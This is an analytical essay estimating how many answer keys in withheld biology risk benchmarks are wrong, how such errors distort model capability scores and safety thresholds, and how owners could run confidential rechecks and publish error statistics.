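The current law, the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, requires a testing company to file the scored questions, acceptable answers and scoring rules with the state, generally within 30 days after the results. These then become public records. The company must also offer candidates a copy of the questions, their own answers and the key. If a candidate or university challenges a question, the company must put the letter and any written reply in a file that anyone can ask to see.

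The law has many exceptions, and it tends to require less disclosure for more specialised tests. One form of the medical school admission test must be disclosed every four years. For Graduate Record Examination advanced subject tests taken by fewer than 5,000 people a year in New York, the interval is eight years. These specialised tests probably need outside readers more than the SAT does, because fewer people can spot a mistake in them.

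The board can publish its questions after use because it can write new ones for the next sitting. Owners of biology tests use the same questions on many models over months or years, and a hazardous question remains hazardous after they retire it. The file of challenges would be easier for them to adopt, because they could publish the number of challenges without revealing any questions.

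## What the public error rates imply for unpublished biology items

Nobody has published an error rate for a withheld biology test, so it has to be inferred from public tests. The error rates people are most likely to use, 57% for virology questions in MMLU and 29% for chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), can't be applied directly to withheld tests. But the audits, combined with what SecureBio has disclosed about its methods, support a rough guess that 5% to 25% of the keys in tests like SecureBio's are wrong. That uncertainty is large enough to change some risk judgements but not others.

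### Why 57% and 29% don't transfer

We can reject 57% as an estimate of the error rate in SecureBio's questions. Only 37 of the 100 virology questions that Gema and colleagues checked had a wrong key or no correct option. Most of those errors probably came from copying a textbook, and SecureBio did not get its questions that way.

Published scores also rule out 57 wrong keys in SecureBio's 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT). With that many, a model that answered every correctly keyed question right and matched 5% of the wrong keys would score only 46%, but Reflection AI's Beam model scored 61%. Even 37 wrong keys would be hard to believe. The hypothetical model would then score 65%, so a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which SecureBio measured at 64.7%, would have had to answer almost every correctly keyed question right.

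The 29% deserves more attention because specialists wrote HLE's questions from scratch. But HLE kept only questions that AI models had failed, which raises the share of wrong keys, and the 29% counts conflicts with published papers. The 18% reported by HLE's makers is not a count of such conflicts, but it is still raised by the way HLE selected questions.

HLE's screen could have made wrong keys at most about five times as common. Dividing the error rates of 18% and 29% by five gives about 4% and 6%, so at least 4% to 6% of HLE's keys would probably still have been wrong without the screen. That range is a useful lower estimate for tests that specialists write without trying to defeat a model.

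### Reasons to expect fewer errors

SecureBio and HLE both paid their question writers, but SecureBio paid for questions that other specialists accepted. If SecureBio also did not screen drafts against models, it skipped the step that probably raised HLE's error rate the most.

The review was probably more thorough than HLE's too, at least for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where a few virologists agreed on each answer.

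The small size of these tests also helps, but only if someone rechecks the questions. If two specialists each spent an hour and a half on every question, rechecking all of HPCT would take 300 hours, and rechecking HLE's 2,500 public questions would take 7,500.

SecureBio, which owns the tests, also has data that outsiders lack. It ran the pre-release GPT-5.5 on its knowledge tests at least ten times and has results from many other models, so it can look for questions where strong models consistently give the same answer that differs from the key.

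### Reasons to expect as many or more

Manuals support the answer to a question about a routine laboratory method. For a question about an uncommon pathogen, there may be two papers that disagree, or none, and then the answer key depends on what the question writer has seen in the lab.

Few people are qualified to dispute the answer to a specialized question. Specialists in a small field may also have trained in the same laboratories, so a reviewer can miss the same error as the author.

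The answer format makes this worse. In VCT, HPCT and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), the whole key is wrong if the writer misjudges one statement, whereas an HLE author usually had to get only one answer right.

No outside readers look for mistakes after release, so errors that survive the first reviews tend to stay. The owner may not notice how many there are, as happened with FrontierMath, where Epoch AI's error figures rose from 7% to 42%.

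I find it hard to see one side clearly winning.

 The missing screen should lower the rate, and the format and the thin literature should raise it, by amounts that nobody has measured.

### A range of 5% to 25%

The low end assumes that SecureBio's authors make mistakes about as often as HLE's did before screening, and that the extra review offsets the errors added by the harder format. The high end assumes that the format and the thin literature raise the error rate about as much as screening did in HLE, which puts it between the published estimates of 18% and 29%.

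Competent people could plausibly produce an error rate at either end of the range. If a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, a 5% error rate means that authors and reviewers together judged 99.1% of statements correctly. The figure is 97.3% for a 15% error rate and 95.3% for a 25% error rate.

The range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. It covers only keys that no correct answer can match. The total share of flawed questions, including those with vague wording or a second defensible answer, is probably higher. MBCT probably belongs near the low end of the range because it covers routine methods that many biologists can check. World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that only a few people have, so it may be near the high end.

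An error rate below 5% would be believable if reviewers had worked out each answer before seeing the key, and one above 25% if SecureBio had replaced questions mainly because models were getting them right. Model scores can't narrow the range much. For example, a score of 64.7% on HPCT is possible with up to 37% of the keys wrong, if the model matched 5% of the wrong keys.

### Reading a score of 61%

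Beam's result on HPCT shows how much the range matters. The table applies the score formula to that result, using two guesses for how often Beam matched a wrong key. The lower guess, 5%, is reasonable unless Beam tends to make the same mistakes as the authors.

| Share of wrong keys | Score ceiling | Accuracy on sound items, if Beam matches 5% of wrong keys | Accuracy, if it matches 30% | Wrong keys among 39 misses, at 5% matching |
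|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 61% | 61% | 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 64% | 63% | About 5 |
| 15% | 85% | 71% | 66% | About 14 |
| 25% | 75% | 80% | 71% | About 24 |

At the low end, Beam fails more than a third of the sound questions. At the high end, it may fail only a fifth of them, and most of its recorded mistakes are due to errors in the test. A reader would draw quite different conclusions from these two cases about how much knowledge Beam still lacks about handling pathogens.

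Answer-key errors hardly change the comparison with experts. Reflection AI used a human reference of 31%, and Beam scored 30 points higher. If 25% of the keys were wrong, Beam matched every wrong key, the experts matched none, and both were equally accurate on the sound questions, Beam would lead by 25 points. Even this implausible case produces a smaller lead than the one Reflection AI measured.

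Five models scored between 60% and 61%. Reflection AI ran each model three times on the 100 questions, so Beam's lead over GLM-5.2, in second place, was one answer in 300. This clustering doesn't establish a ceiling, because models also cluster at scores that others exceed. On MBCT, five models scored about 52% while two others reached 59%. GPT-5.5 also scored 64.7%, above the 60% to 61% cluster, though possibly on an earlier release of HPCT.

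Item-level results would help separate wrong keys from model errors. If the five models missed mostly the same questions and gave the same answers to them, wrong keys would be a likely explanation. Most of the misses would be model errors if each model missed different questions.

Refusals also lower scores, and developers already correct for them where they can. Beam refused 4.9% of the WCB questions, and excluding those raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. Reflection AI did not count refusals separately on HPCT, so some of Beam's 39 misses there may be refusals. The correction for wrong keys could be as large as 19 points, compared with 1.9 points for refusals on WCB.

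### When a low score misleads

The dangerous mistake is to conclude that a model is safely below a threshold when wrong keys have lowered its score. Suppose a developer decides in advance to add safeguards when a model reaches 80% on a test. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model whose answers match none of those keys needs 84% accuracy on the sound questions to trigger the rule. With 15% wrong keys, it needs 94%. With 25%, even a model that answers every question correctly scores 75%, so it never triggers the rule.

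A threshold based on experts is safer, because wrong keys lower the experts' scores too. It can still fail when a model is close to the experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a model that scored roughly on par with the expert baseline on VCT and HPCT. For example, a model and a group of experts might both score 30%, with the experts matching 35% of the wrong keys and the model matching 5%. The model would then be about 2 points more accurate than the experts if 5% of the keys were wrong, 5 points if 15% were wrong, and 10 points if 25% were wrong.

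The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that every model tested, including OpenAI's open-weight models, beat the average human score of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. Answer-key errors could matter for the protocol result, but they matter less for the virology result, where they would only have made the models' lead look smaller. The protocol keys are probably better than most because the question writers planted the mistakes themselves. But the scientists' consensus answer matched the key only 54% of the time, and it would be useful to know how many of the answers that didn't match would also have worked.

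Wrong keys can also shrink the differences between models' scores. Reflection AI rates risk by what Beam adds to comparable open models. The 13 models it tested on HPCT scored from 48.3% to 61%, a spread of about 13 points. If a quarter of the keys are wrong and all the models match those wrong keys equally often, the real spread is about 17 points. A new model may therefore add more than its score suggests, although correcting for this wouldn't separate Beam from the four models that scored within a point of it.

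Once a developer assumes that a model has a capability, errors in the test can no longer cause the developer to miss it. Anthropic made this assumption for Claude Opus 4 when it activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. It did so because rising scores meant that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Wrong answer keys could have delayed that decision by lowering the scores, but they can't reverse it. Anthropic accepted that Claude Mythos 5.1 had this first level of capability, which it calls CB-1.

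### How developers judge the higher threshold

The open question for the strongest models is whether they cross CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic has judged that none of its recent models does. But in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

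By November 2026, assessments relied heavily on exercises with experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which describes teams working with the model on set scenarios and graders rating their reports. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

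These exercises have no answer key, so key errors do not affect them directly. They rely instead on graders' opinions, which can also be wrong, and on participants' guesses about what they could have done alone. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A threshold without a stated number is less affected by a ceiling in the scores, but it is also harder for outsiders to check.

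### Does other evidence make up for bad keys?

Some people would say that wrong keys are tolerable because no developer bases a decision on one test alone. Reflection AI used four knowledge tests, tasks for AI agents and a test of refusals. SecureBio also had three biologists with PhDs talk to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. If one test has a bad key, developers should be able to tell from the other evidence that something is wrong.

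This is true of a different kind of evidence. Beam came first of 13 models on HPCT but eleventh on a DNA design task that a program scores with fixed rules. Nobody could have predicted the design result from the knowledge tests, and errors in HPCT's answer key don't affect it.

The argument for averaging is much less convincing for the four knowledge tests. Averaging over several tests reduces random scatter, but it doesn't remove the error from wrong keys, which nearly always lower a strong model's score. If 15% of the keys in each test are wrong, the average score is too low, just as each test's score is. Agreement between the tests would look like confirmation even though they all share this error.

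Errors in different tests may also be related. SecureBio made all four tests and modelled HPCT and MBCT on VCT. Its descriptions of VCT and HPCT list the same topics: virus isolation, genetic manipulation, tissue culture and experimental troubleshooting. If the same virologists worked on both tests, or if different virologists with training in similar laboratories did, a shared misconception could produce wrong keys in both.

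A mistaken belief that experts share could even affect the exercises with experts. For example, suppose most yogurt specialists wrongly believe that a certain culture never grows below 30 °C. A question writer would record "it will not grow" as the answer, and a grader would call a recipe that uses 28 °C infeasible. A model that correctly treated 28 °C as warm enough would lose points on the test and get a low rating in the exercise, and the two results would seem to support each other.

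So the variety argument depends on how different the pieces of evidence are. A laboratory result or a program's fixed rules can expose a mistaken belief among specialists, but another hundred questions from the same group probably can't.

### What a confidential recheck could establish

The cheapest way to narrow the 5% to 25% range would be to let outside specialists recheck a random sample of questions in confidence. If they find no wrong key among $n$ questions, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

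$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty.

| Questions checked, no wrong key found | Upper limit, large test | Upper limit, test with 100 questions | Upper limit, large test, if reviewers miss 40% of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 23% |
| 50 | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 0% | 5% |

Even a sample of 20 questions would be informative. If 25% of the keys were wrong, the sample would contain no wrong keys only about 0.3% of the time. If 5% were wrong, this would happen 36% of the time. A sample with no wrong keys would therefore make the high end of the range very unlikely, but it couldn't show that the test was good.

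If the reviewers find errors, the estimate is less precise. Five wrong keys in a sample of 50 suggest an error rate of 10%, but are compatible with anything from about 3% to 22%. For a more precise estimate, the owner might as well have all 100 HPCT questions checked.

The last column of the table shows the effect of reviewers missing errors, using an illustrative miss rate of 40%. Reviewers of hard biology questions will miss some errors. They can also object to correct keys, and Gema and colleagues' annotators agreed less on virology than on chemistry or logic. Each objection therefore needs a second review that considers the question writer's reasons for the key.

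The owner could measure the miss rate by planting errors. It would change the keys of, say, ten extra questions whose answers it is confident about, mix them into the sample and count how many of the wrong keys the reviewers catch. If they catch six, the best guess is that they miss 40% of errors, although ten questions leave a lot of uncertainty. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, which an author and several reviewers have already missed.

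The limits in the table hold only for random samples. If the owner picks the 50 questions, the result applies only to those 50. An outsider should draw the sample from a complete, numbered list that the owner has fixed beforehand. Leaving out the most sensitive questions would weaken the result, because those may have the least published research and the fewest qualified reviewers. Questions where models disagree with the key are also worth checking, but the reviewers should report them separately.

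*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had beginners answer confidential questions, including 40 from HPCT and 40 from MBCT. Showing a similar number to a few vetted specialists would probably be no riskier, so secrecy is a weaker objection to expert review than it seems.

### What could be published

SecureBio already has rules that would allow most of this. In its principles for model assessments, it promises to report only summary statistics, so that developers can't single out particular questions. It also promises to say whether anything it leaves out materially affects its conclusions. It publishes corrections to its reports. It never shares some of its questions with anyone outside, and it compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest.

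That comparison is designed to catch leaks, because a model that has seen the shared questions should do better on them than on the hidden ones. The comparison would not reveal a high error rate, since wrong keys lower both scores equally if they are equally common in both sets. But if the two scores are close, the model probably hasn't memorised wrong keys, which makes a low matching rate in the formula easier to defend when interpreting a score.

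When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it does not give the developer the solutions. This protects the test but prevents the developer's biologists from checking the solutions, so an outside recheck would be more valuable for these tests than for the ones developers run themselves.

An owner could publish the following figures without revealing a question:

- how many questions the reviewers checked, out of how many, and who drew the sample
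- how many specialists checked each question, and whether they answered before seeing the key
- how many keys they objected to, and how many objections the owner accepted
- how many planted errors they caught
- how much each model's score changed after the corrections
- how many questions almost no model ever answered in line with the key

The last figure needs no reviewers, because Reflection AI already has 39 attempts at every HPCT question, three from each of 13 models. If only ten questions had almost no attempts that matched the key, most of the wrong keys would probably be among those ten, except where the models made the same error as the question's author. The owner could then assess the high end of the range with little extra work.

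The owner could also say why some questions remained unsettled. Zhai and colleagues labelled each uncertain question in HLE with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. For a withheld test, publishing the number of questions under each label would be enough. For example, a statement that eight of 100 keys depend on unpublished experience contains nothing an attacker could use.

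An outsider has read secret material and published a judgement on it before. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used non-public material from Anthropic to review the company's argument that the risk from AI models automating research was very low. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers say they received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and that they tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. A check of an answer key would be easier to report than METR's check of an argument, because the main result is a count.
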